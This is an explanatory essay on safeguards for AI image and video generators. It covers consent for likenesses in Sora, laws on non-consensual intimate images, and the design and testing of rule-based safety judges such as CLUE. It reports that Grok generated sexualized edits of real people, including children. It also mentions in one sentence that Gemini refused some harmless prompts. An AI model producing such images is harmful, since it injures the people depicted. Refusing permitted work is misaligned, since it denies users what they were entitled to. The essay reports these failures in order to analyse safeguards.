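By March 2026 OpenAI had also begun to let users make videos from photographs of family and friends, provided the user attested that everyone in the photograph had consented. An attestation is much weaker evidence of consent than enrollment, because it comes from the person who wants the video. OpenAI put stricter guardrails on these videos than on those with characters, and stricter ones still on pictures of children. These limits reduce the damage a false attestation can do, but they don't make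 one less likely. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* points out that the company gave no external evaluation data. Sora closed on April 26, so there was little time to learn how often users lied.

People who have died cannot enroll, and Sora's block on public figures did not at first cover them. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his family found disrespectful, and OpenAI stopped the videos at the estate's request. A law review article, *Forgiveness Before Permission*, criticizes this approach because it leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. It contrasts King's case with that of Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer who enrolled and let the public make videos of him.

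OpenAI conceded in the system card that some misuse is "more contextual" and requires "additional information" to evaluate. For those cases it relied on user reports, human review and the ability to trace a video back to Sora, all of which apply after the video exists.

### The Grok images

The best-known recent failure involved much easier cases. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) recounts that people used this to undress children in these photographs and put them in sexualized positions.

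Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate of sexualized images that appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's pictures, so "at least" overstates its certainty. Nobody disputes that Grok produced a great many sexualized pictures of real people.

A guardrail could have caught most of these requests without recognizing any faces. The user had supplied a photograph, so the person in it was probably real, and the request was to remove their clothes. Only consent was unknown. In such cases a service can assume the person has not consented, and a child's consent would make no difference.

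X first restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reports that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called this "not a solution", and that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the same weekend. A subscription can help identify the user, but it doesn't show whether the person in the photograph agreed. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the change a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

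The new rule depends on two facts that Grok could check: whether the user had uploaded a photograph of a person, and whether the result would show that person in revealing clothes. It does not mention consent, which Grok could not check. The rule therefore also blocks a swimwear designer who wants to see her own design on herself, even though she consents. This is easy to defend, because she loses a convenience while the people the rule protects avoid a serious injury. Such a rule is also much easier for a judge to apply.

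The regulators have been slower. Ofcom opened its case on January 12 and decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That left X, the platform where the images spread. As of October 14, the case was still open and Ofcom had made no finding of a breach (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom did discover that pornography behind X's age gates sometimes reached accounts whose owners had not proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom said it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content.

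The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 into Grok's compliance with the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Vergnolle, who regards the investigation as a test of that law, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If those reports are right, the company put so little effort into applying any written principles that the limits of such principles had little to do with the failure.

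### What the law makes decisive

Laws on intimate images depend on consent as much as company policies do. Because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, these laws either require someone to provide that information or require precautions that work without it.

The US Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025. Its criminal part took effect immediately and prohibits knowingly publishing authentic or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (IAPP, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to give people a way to request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual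 Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The request comes from the person who knows whether they agreed, so the platform does not have to guess from the image. Once it has removed one image, it can find identical copies automatically. But this process can start only after the image is online and the victim has found it. These provisions also concern publication, so they give developers no direct instruction about what an image generator may draw.

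The EU has gone further and regulated the generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces that the new ban took effect on December 2. According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), the ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

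A judge can check a picture for nudity and realism, but not for consent. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated this. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the political agreement reached in May, which bans systems sold for making non-consensual sexual images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A general-purpose generator can therefore comply without knowing who consented. The simplest way to comply is to refuse every sexual image of an identifiable person, which is stricter than the law's wording but requires less guesswork.

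It is not yet clear what counts as "reasonable". In March, the European Parliament's position on the *Artificial Intelligence Act* was to exempt systems with "effective" safety measures, whereas a reasonable measure can still fail fairly often. The ban also needs enforcement against companies that never intended to comply. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on December 3 that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but those sites are the obvious test of it. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

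In October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill to ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of people's appearance and voice without their consent, whether or not the imitations are sexual. Someone turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without asking, as B.T. reports in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She hoped the law could take effect at the turn of the year, but the bill still needed parliament's approval, as The News International noted in *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

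The Danish bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses a serious danger to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). A judge applying this rule would need to know about consent, then the maker's purpose, then the likely effect on the public.

### Satire, news, medicine and audience

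A realistic picture of a well-known banker grinning beside a chart of rising share prices could illustrate a satirical column about greed, appear in an advertisement that the banker approved, or serve as bait for a fraud. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) describes scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which AI-generated or manipulated public figures appear to have profited from an investment. People who click are typically sent to a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

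The Commission suggests that Meta verify who is behind an advertisement, make scams easier to report, and exchange warning signs with banks. These remedies have little to do with the pictures, which is sensible because the account and the linked page contain most of the evidence of fraud. The company that made the generator sees neither. It could refuse all realistic pictures of bankers with share charts, which would stop the satirist too, or it could make the picture traceable and leave the rest to the platform.

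Labels help viewers tell news from invention. A picture of a flooded high street is useful reporting if the flood happened, but may cause panic if it didn't. Any picture approved by a judge in front of the generator will be synthetic, so the judge can at least make sure that it carries a mark. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label tells viewers that AI made the picture, but not whether the picture is accurate. A generated reconstruction of a real flood may be more truthful than a genuine photograph with the wrong date.

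In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini sometimes drew historical figures, such as German soldiers from 1943, with ethnicities that made no sense for the setting. Google suspended the generation of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge, published an explanation on February 23. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would not always get the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

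"Show a range of people" is a reasonable principle for pictures of dog walkers, but it lacked an exception for historical scenes. Applying that exception takes knowledge of history that the picture does not contain. This problem is milder than consent because the missing fact is public. A judge can spot the mistake if it has the prompt, the picture and information about what the German army looked like in 1943. When Google restored the feature that August, it excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

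Medical use falls in between. A nurse preparing a leaflet on breast self-examination needs a picture that a general policy against nudity would block. The nurse can state the purpose in the prompt, but anyone can type "for a medical leaflet". A hospital that buys access to the generator can establish the purpose once, by contract, for all its staff. The judge then receives a policy written for that hospital and need not assess each user's honesty.

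The product can also indicate who will see an image. A severed hand on a dinner plate suits a horror film poster but would upset a class of six-year-olds. The developer of a school app knows who its users are and can write a stricter policy for them. In a service open to everyone, users may also lie about their age. OpenAI applied tighter limits in Sora to users it believed to be under 18 and was investing in ways to predict age, so it used a second model's guess when it didn't know how old a user was.

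### Broad bans and room for satire

One argument for banning all realistic pictures of real people is that any narrower rule is hard to enforce. A service that allows such pictures with permission has to establish identity and consent, and it will make mistakes at both steps that harm the people pictured. Private individuals are the most vulnerable, because they have no staff to search for misuse and may learn of a picture only after their colleagues have seen it. A ban also means that whoever reviews a request doesn't have to decide whether a joke is satire. The service still has to notice that a person is real, but uploads and names in prompts help with that.

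The main argument against a ban is that people in power seldom agree to be mocked. If a cartoonist needs a minister's permission to draw the minister asleep in parliament, the minister can veto the criticism. Cartoonists have never needed this permission when they work by hand. A ban would also stop a history teacher from illustrating a lesson on Churchill. Even OpenAI and the King estate, in their joint statement on the King videos, acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures. But OpenAI added that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness.

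OpenAI has tried both opt-out and opt-in rules for depicting public figures. When it built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, explained that it did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve protection. Six months later, Sora 2 blocked depictions of public figures unless they opted in. Video with sound is more convincing than a still picture, which may justify some of the difference. But an opt-in rule restricts satire much more, because few of its targets will opt in.

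The disagreement narrows if the rule depends on what the picture shows. Sexual images of real people do severe harm and are seldom necessary to make a political point, so a service loses little by refusing them all. The free speech argument is much stronger for a picture of a clothed politician in an absurd situation, and a visible label reduces the risk of deception. The remaining cases are mostly realistic pictures of public figures doing something discreditable that they might really have done, such as taking an envelope of cash. A screenshot can lose the label, and people who see the picture later may believe it.

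Any such compromise must also define "public figure". The term covers a head of government but not the friend on the sofa, and a school principal in a local dispute or a teenager whose video went viral could be classed either way. An opt-out list avoids the definition by letting people decide for themselves. But the service must then be able to recognize everyone on the list, which requires their photographs and a matching threshold, and false matches will increase as more people sign up.

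## Rewriting a principle so that a model can check it against a picture

X's rule against putting real people in revealing clothing replaced a question about consent with a question about clothes that a judge can answer from the picture. But people can disagree about what counts as "revealing", and a judge may flag a backless evening dress in one picture and pass it in the next. A developer who wants consistent verdicts can try to rewrite the rule so that almost nothing in it is a matter of opinion.

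*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Rutgers University, describes a system built on this idea called CLUE, for "Constitutional MLLM Judge". MLLM is another term for a vision-language model. CLUE checks a picture against a constitution of 14 rules, nine about sexual content and five about injury and death, then returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a list of the broken rules. Nobody has to label training images for it, so a company can change a rule and apply the new version at once, which helps when policies differ between products.

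### Making the rule objective

One of the original rules banned pictures of people or animals with "visible, bloody injuries that appear shocking and seem likely to cause their imminent death". CLUE first has a language model explain how objective each rule is and score it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 9, a language model rewrites the rule, and the cycle repeats until the rule scores at least 9.

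The original injury rule scored 7, and the rewritten version scored 9. The new version drops "appear shocking" and bans bloody injuries that "indicate imminent death based on the severity of the injury". Whether a wound is shocking depends on the viewer, but its severity is at least a property of the wound. Applying the rule still takes judgment, because a small bullet hole can kill, while a cut to the scalp can bleed heavily and heal in a week.

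Half of the 14 rules initially scored below 9. The lowest score, 6, went to a ban on showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way". The new version forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs. A person can adjust such numbers by hand, so a stricter product could set the limit at 60 degrees.

The score is imprecise. The ban on showing anyone taking a shower or bath has the same wording in the original and rewritten constitutions, yet it scores 10 in one and 9 in the other. An error of one point can decide whether CLUE rewrites a rule. The score also measures only how clear a rule is, so a clear but pointless rule, such as a ban on pictures of green hats, would presumably score very well.

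### Splitting the rule into preconditions

A clear rule can still be too long for a model to apply correctly. In November 2024, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture and one of the longer rules, and it reached the wrong verdict in all ten attempts. When they asked about a single condition from the rule, it answered correctly.

CLUE therefore has a language model split each rule into preconditions, which are simple yes-or-no statements. The injury rule becomes

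$$\text{violation} = (\text{people} \lor \text{animals}) \land \text{bloody injuries} \land \text{imminent death}$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". A picture breaks the rule only if a person or an animal is visible, the body has visible, bloody injuries, and those injuries indicate imminent death. The language model does this once for each rule, and CLUE reuses the result for every picture. Without this step, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 82.7 percent with one judge model and from 86.2 to 82.2 percent with another.

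Checking every precondition of 14 rules would take dozens of questions per picture, so CLUE first discards the rules that are plainly irrelevant. It uses CLIP, a small model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. If the similarity between the picture and a rule is 0.22 or less, CLUE skips the rule. This removed 67 percent of the rules and kept 96.6 percent of those that the test pictures broke. CLUE cannot recover the remaining 3.4 percent, because the judge never receives those rules.

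### Correcting two biases

The judge now gets one question for each remaining precondition, for example whether the injuries in the picture indicate imminent death. A vision-language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so CLUE can measure how strongly it leans toward one answer. The score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Counting any score above 0.5 as a yes works badly, because the wording of a question can push the model toward one answer whatever the picture shows. InternVL2-76B, the largest judge model in the study, gave scores below 0.5 on the imminent-death question for a large share of the pictures that did show such injuries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, from which the model has learned that such injuries are very unlikely.

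To measure this bias, CLUE asks the same question with no picture attached. If $b$ is the score without the picture, CLUE rejects the precondition when

$$s - b < -0.3\,b$$

and accepts it when

$$s - b > 0.8\,(1 - b)$$

Suppose the no-image score for the imminent-death question is 0.10. CLUE then rejects the precondition if the score with the picture is below $0.10 - 0.03 = 0.07$, and accepts it if the score is above $0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82$. A score of 0.40 with the picture would count as a "no" under the 0.5 cut-off, but here it is four times the no-image score and lies between the two limits, so CLUE examines the case further. If the no-image score had been 0.60, CLUE would reject the precondition because 0.40 is below the lower limit of 0.42.

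The surroundings of the main object cause another bias. InternVL2-8B, a smaller judge model, classified an animal's throat as slit when the picture showed blood on the ground and on the animal's legs but no cut to the throat. A bare chest can likewise lead a model to classify a person's lower body as unclothed, probably because the two often occur together in its training pictures.

CLUE uses an object detector to find the part of the picture that the precondition is about, then blanks out that part and runs the question again. If the score drops by more than 0.6, the answer depended on that part, and CLUE accepts the precondition.

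For example, a picture of a deer lying beside a bloodstained road might score 0.68 on the imminent-death question, between the two limits. If the score falls to 0.05 without the deer, the drop is 0.63 and CLUE accepts the "yes". If it falls only to 0.55, the blood on the road produced most of the "yes", and CLUE moves on to step-by-step reasoning, in which the judge writes out its reasoning freely and then condenses it into a short verdict with an explanation. According to the supplement to *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, only 3.2 percent of preconditions get this far, but leaving out the reasoning lowered InternVL2-8B's accuracy from 87.4 to 82.5 percent.

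The published algorithm makes the no-image comparison before it tests the surroundings. A picture that scores above 0.82 passes immediately, so a very bloody road could still produce a confident wrong answer that no later step corrects. The surroundings test also contributed little on its own, raising recall from 90.5 to 91.2 percent and lowering the average number of step-by-step reasoning rounds per picture from 1.32 to 1.16. Bias correction as a whole had a much larger effect, raising InternVL2-8B's accuracy from 66.6 to 87.4 percent.

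### Results and running costs

Existing test sets used vague rules such as "no sexual content", so Wang and colleagues made their own test set. For each rule, they used an image generator to make 40 to 60 pictures that broke it and about as many that came close without breaking it. They then removed low-quality pictures and those that did not match their prompts, which left about 700 pictures that broke a rule and 700 that came close.

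The CLUE paper compared its method with a single query that gave the judge the whole constitution and asked for a yes or no. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy and recall, assuming the two halves of the test set are equal in size.

| Judge model | Method | Accuracy | Violations caught (recall) | Borderline pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One query | 68.0% | 36.7% | 1% |
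| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLUE | 86.3% | 88.9% | 16% |
| InternVL2-8B | One query | 65.9% | 32.3% | under 1% |
| InternVL2-8B | CLUE | 87.4% | 91.2% | 16% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | One query | 66.6% | 80.0% | 47% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | CLUE | 86.2% | 93.6% | 21% |
| InternVL2-76B | One query | 85.5% | 79.7% | 9% |
| InternVL2-76B | CLUE | 94.8% | 95.9% | 6% |

With the two smallest models, CLUE more than doubled recall but flagged many more borderline pictures. The two larger models improved on both counts.

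On the injury rule, however, the simpler method did better. With InternVL2-76B, the single query judged every picture correctly, while CLUE judged 96.3 percent correctly. Asking only whether the picture was unfit for public viewing, without mentioning any rule, also gave a perfect result. The borderline pictures were probably too easy. Their starting prompts include a man with a scraped knee and a patient with a bandaged arm, but no large, bloody wound that the victim would survive. The words "imminent death" are in the rule to separate such wounds from fatal ones, so the test hardly covers the difficult part of the rule.

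CLUE's largest gain was on the rule against "kissing with teeth exposed", where accuracy rose from 54.4 to 96.7 percent. A general model has no reason to treat exposed teeth as a sign of harm, but it doesn't need to if it is asked about teeth directly.

Answering all these questions takes time. CLUE needed 22 seconds per picture with InternVL2-8B on one Nvidia A100 chip, and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four of them. At 4 billion images a week, the larger version would need about 2.7 million such chips running continuously. Newer chips are faster, but a large service would still use a method like this on only a fraction of its pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts to train a smaller judge model that answers in one step. The compact judge model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) splits the work in a similar way, producing quick labels for routine traffic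 and written reasoning for audits and policy review.

### Agreement with the rule and agreement with people

The image generator made the test pictures from the rewritten rules, so a label records whether a picture fits a rule, not whether anyone found it harmful. For the rule about women's breasts, the starting prompts for the violating pictures describe a woman in a bra, and the starting prompt for the harmless ones is "A nude man". Many viewers would consider the nude man a violation and the woman in a bra harmless.

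Wang and colleagues also tested CLUE on a modified constitution. They changed "lying on a bed" to "lying on the grass" and "kissing with teeth exposed" to "kissing with eyes closed", and added a ban on showing cannibalism. With InternVL2-8B, the F1 score was 0.872, almost the same as the 0.879 on the original rules. This is evidence that CLUE adapts to new rules, as they argue, but a high score on such a test doesn't show that the rules are sensible, since the modified constitution bans people from lying on the grass.

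The clearest evidence for rewriting has the same limitation, because the rewrite changed what the rule prohibits. On 50 violating and 50 borderline pictures, accuracy was 74 percent for the rule against legs spread "in a suggestive way" and 98 percent for the version with the 90-degree limit. The new version prohibits a picture of a diver doing the splits beside a pool but allows a sexualized pose with the legs at 60 degrees.

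Other rules in the constitution ban innocent scenes. The rule about showers bans an ordinary shampoo advertisement. A picture of a parent hugging a sick child on a bed breaks the rule against two people lying on a bed and touching. A picture of a fully clothed gardener pulling weeds may break the rule against bending over with the buttocks level with the torso.

Lawyers have long discussed this trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) contrasts a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. The speed limit is easy to apply, but it penalizes a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and permits 50 in thick fog. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow on why rules take more work to write, since somebody has to decide their content in advance, while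 standards take more work to apply, since somebody has to decide what they require in each case. A service with billions of pictures has good reason to do the work in advance, provided that the resulting rule covers the harm.

### How a reliable rule can miss most of the harm

The share of harmful pictures that a judge catches under a rule is roughly

$$\text{harm caught} \approx \text{share of harm the rule covers} \times \text{judge's recall on the rule}$$

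CLUE's test measures only the judge's recall. The share of harm that the rule covers can be much lower, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a service checks 1,000 pictures of people in swimwear, and a large panel of viewers considers 200 of them sexualized. The 90-degree rule applies to 100 of the pictures, of which 60 are sexualized and 40 show divers, gymnasts and yoga teachers. Even a judge that applies the rule perfectly therefore catches only 30 percent of the sexualized pictures and misses the other 140.

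Suppose the service keeps the word "suggestive" instead, and the judge agrees with the panel on 74 percent of the sexualized pictures and 74 percent of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | 90-degree rule, applied perfectly | "Suggestive", applied with 74% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized pictures caught, out of 200 | 60 | 148 |
| Harmless pictures blocked, out of 800 | 40 | 208 |
| Accuracy against the panel | 82% | 74% |
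| F1 score against the panel | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The vague rule catches more than twice as much of the harm as the 90-degree rule, but it also blocks five times as many harmless pictures. The 90-degree rule has higher accuracy, while the vague rule has a higher F1 score. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse either result, so a developer has to find out how much of the harm a rule covers before choosing it.

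Wang and colleagues argue that a developer can break a broad idea like "sexual content" into several objective parts, and their constitution does this with nine rules. Together the nine must cover more than the 90-degree rule does alone, although each also flags some harmless pictures, as the 90-degree rule does with gardeners and divers. To measure the coverage, the developer would need people to judge a sample of pictures without seeing the rules.

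### Tests on other people's rules

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, came somewhat closer to such a test. They ran CLUE with a newer model, Gemma 4 26B, on four sets of rules that real organizations use. An image generator made these pictures too, but the violations for food, construction and advertising come from real inspection records and rulings, so someone other than the researchers had decided that the rule was broken. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, including those of GUARDEN, which Kim and colleagues designed.

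| Rules | Direct query | CLUE | GUARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety code | 45.4 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| New York City building code | 78.6 | 72.1 | 86.4 |
| Meta's community standards | 26.6 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| UK advertising code | 57.1 | 44.2 | 74.9 |

CLUE beat a direct query by a wide margin on rules and pictures made for it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it was again much better on food and on Meta's standards, but worse on construction and advertising. On advertising, it caught about as many violations as the direct query, but its precision works out at roughly 37 percent, against 57 percent for the direct query. Kim and colleagues had little reason to tune CLUE, a rival to their own system, so it might do better in someone else's tests.

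Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to CLUE's flat lists of preconditions. GUARDEN also splits rules into simple statements, but it arranges them in a tree with "and", "or" and "not", so it can represent exceptions. It then uses separate programs to locate objects, read text and estimate distances. This reduced false alarms from striking details. For pictures with blood or injuries, the direct query wrongly reported a violation in 20.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for GUARDEN.

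A tidy formula does not make every part of a rule visible, however. Since 2022, the UK advertising code has barred gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to under-18s. Kim and colleagues translate this as

$$(\text{character} \lor \text{text} \lor \text{whole ad}) \land \lnot\,\text{mitigation}$$

where each of the first three terms means that this element appeals strongly to minors, and $\lnot$ means "not". A judge can examine a cartoon mascot. Whether the advertiser has taken steps to mitigate the appeal may be an outside fact, and the picture alone may not settle it.

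Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *RuleSafe-VL* when they split platform policies into 93 simple conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 out of 100 on conditions about visible content, but 67.4 on conditions about purpose, such as whether a post aims to raise awareness. The models also struggled to work out how conditions modify one another, with the best scoring 64.8 compared with 86.7 for human experts. Splitting a rule therefore helps most when its parts describe visible content, but combining those parts is a separate skill.

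### Do people judge rules by checking facts?

CLUE assumes that a picture breaks a rule exactly when all the preconditions are true. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each rule listed three forbidden features, such as a dog being large or looking aggressive.

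One group of participants reported which features a picture or comment had, without knowing about any rule. A second group saw the rule and said whether the picture or comment broke it. For each rule, each group gave 20 answers on each of 2,000 pictures or comments. The two methods should have given the same result, but the first group's feature reports implied more violations than the second group found. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the features were for.

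Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. For example, a person may call a dog large and still hesitate to say that its owner has broken the rules. They warn that splitting a judgment into factual checks can create "a false promise of objectivity". A judge like CLUE, which checks only facts, may therefore be harsher than the people whose rule it applies.

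The experiment did not involve vision-language models, so the size of any such effect in CLUE is unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues also leave open which way of judging is correct. For example, if a building bans large dogs, a neighbor who had to give up a Great Dane might prefer the factual check.

### Auditing and revising explicit rules

The best argument for a rule like the 90-degree limit is that people can see its flaws. If a judge blocks a picture of a diver as "suggestive", the developer learns only that the judge found it suggestive. If CLUE blocks it, the record shows the rule and which of its preconditions the judge accepted. The developer can then add an exception for sports, run the old pictures through the new rule and count how many verdicts change. Anyone who reads CLUE's constitution can also see that it bans showers, whereas a model that judges "sexual content" without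 written rules may ban them without anybody knowing.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that AI constitutions borrow the "void for vagueness" doctrine, under which US courts can strike down laws too unclear to guide behavior. CLUE's minimum score of 9 is a crude version of this doctrine, though CLUE has no equivalent test for rules that are clear but too broad.

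Evidence from real posts also suggests that more explicit rules help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and asked vision-language models to moderate them. Adding detailed rules to the category names roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25 percent. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), an audit model reviewed 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit. Giving it the full text of the rules instead of only their titles reduced measured ambiguity by 10.8 percentage points.

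The Bluesky result is the stronger support because people had judged the posts themselves. But its detailed rules spelled out what each category covers and which exceptions apply, rather than replacing the category with something easier to measure, as the 90-degree limit does. A developer can often add such detail to a rule without changing its subject.

An exception is only useful if the system can recognize when it applies. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. Facebook's automated system removed it, although the written policy allowed nudity for this purpose. The system had found the nipples, which are easy to detect. But according to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, it had failed to recognize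 the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese and showed that the exception applied.

Because the exception was in writing, the board could show that the removal contradicted the company's own policy. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), the board also urged the company to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals. The company improved its text detection in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, in one 30-day period in 2023, this helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers then allowed.

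CLUE's rule about breasts has no medical exception, so it would block the picture from Brazil and the nurse's leaflet on self-examination. A developer could add an exception once a complaint or an audit of blocked pictures revealed the mistake. Harmful pictures that no rule covers are harder to find, because CLUE allows them and records no violation to review. Someone has to look through a sample of the pictures it allowed to find them.

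## Using example images where wording runs out

An audit of allowed pictures will turn up some mistakes that a developer can fix by changing the written principles, such as a missing medical exception, and others that are hard to fix that way. Suppose reviewers look at 50 pictures of cut hands for the scout leader's first-aid poster and agree that 12 are too gruesome, but every attempt to write down the difference, such as "no visible muscle" or "no more than a teaspoon of blood", misclassifies some of the pictures. The developer can then keep all 50 pictures with the reviewers' decisions and have the judge compare each new picture with the ones most like it. A picture used this way is called a precedent, a term from the courts.

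The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* in 1964. Ohio had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Les Amants*, a French film about a love affair, and the Court overturned the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that states could ban only hard-core pornography, and that he might never manage to define it, but "I know it when I see it". The remark gave other judges no test to apply, but the decision gave them an example of a film that was permitted.

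### What a description can lose

Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognize, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed participants a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him did 25 percent worse than the others at picking him out of eight photographs.

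Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, and a few found none, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. Participants who described the robber straight after the video were only 4 percent less likely to identify him. In a second version, run by 23 laboratories, participants waited 20 minutes before describing him and were 16 percent less likely to identify him. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. According to *why do words hurt*, researchers have also found it for colors, voices, music and abstract figures.

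These experiments tested people's memory of a face they could no longer see, whereas a judge can look at the picture while applying a rule, so they don't show that written rules are useless for pictures. Descriptions can also convey a lot. In *Let's talk about faces*, two people each looked at one photograph and talked to decide whether both photographs showed the same person. They were right 72 percent of the time, about 10 percent less than people who saw both photographs. The extra mistakes all came from taking photographs of different people for the same person.

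The practical lesson is to store the decided picture itself, since a written summary may leave out the detail that mattered.

### Building and searching a library

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built at Meta to check prompts. Its library held about 3,500 safe prompts and 3,500 unsafe ones, each with a label and an explanation. For every new prompt, the system retrieved the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones. A language model trained for the task then used all four to classify the new prompt.

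A developer can update such a library within hours, without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues tried their judge on an unfamiliar collection of prompts, and it scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all cut-offs. After they added 1,691 new examples, it scored 0.791. The test was lenient, though, because many of the new examples came from the same collection as the test prompts. The safe prompts in that collection were also captions of ordinary photographs, which a model may recognize by their style alone.

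Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, applied the idea to images. Each of their precedents has five parts:

$$(x, y, l, r, p)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ a caption, $l$ the label (violation or not), $r$ the reason for the decision, and $p$ the policy. One precedent shows a hand holding a pill bottle with the word "Drugs" on it. Its label is "violation", its policy covers illegal activity, and its reason is that the picture suggests drug use.

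People supply only the image, the policy and the label. A vision-language model writes the caption, decides whether the image breaks the policy, and gives a reason. If its decision matches the human label, the precedent enters the library. Otherwise the model checks its caption for anything it missed or misread, revises the caption and decides again. In one case the model had overlooked a prohibition sign that made the picture a possible attack on a religion.

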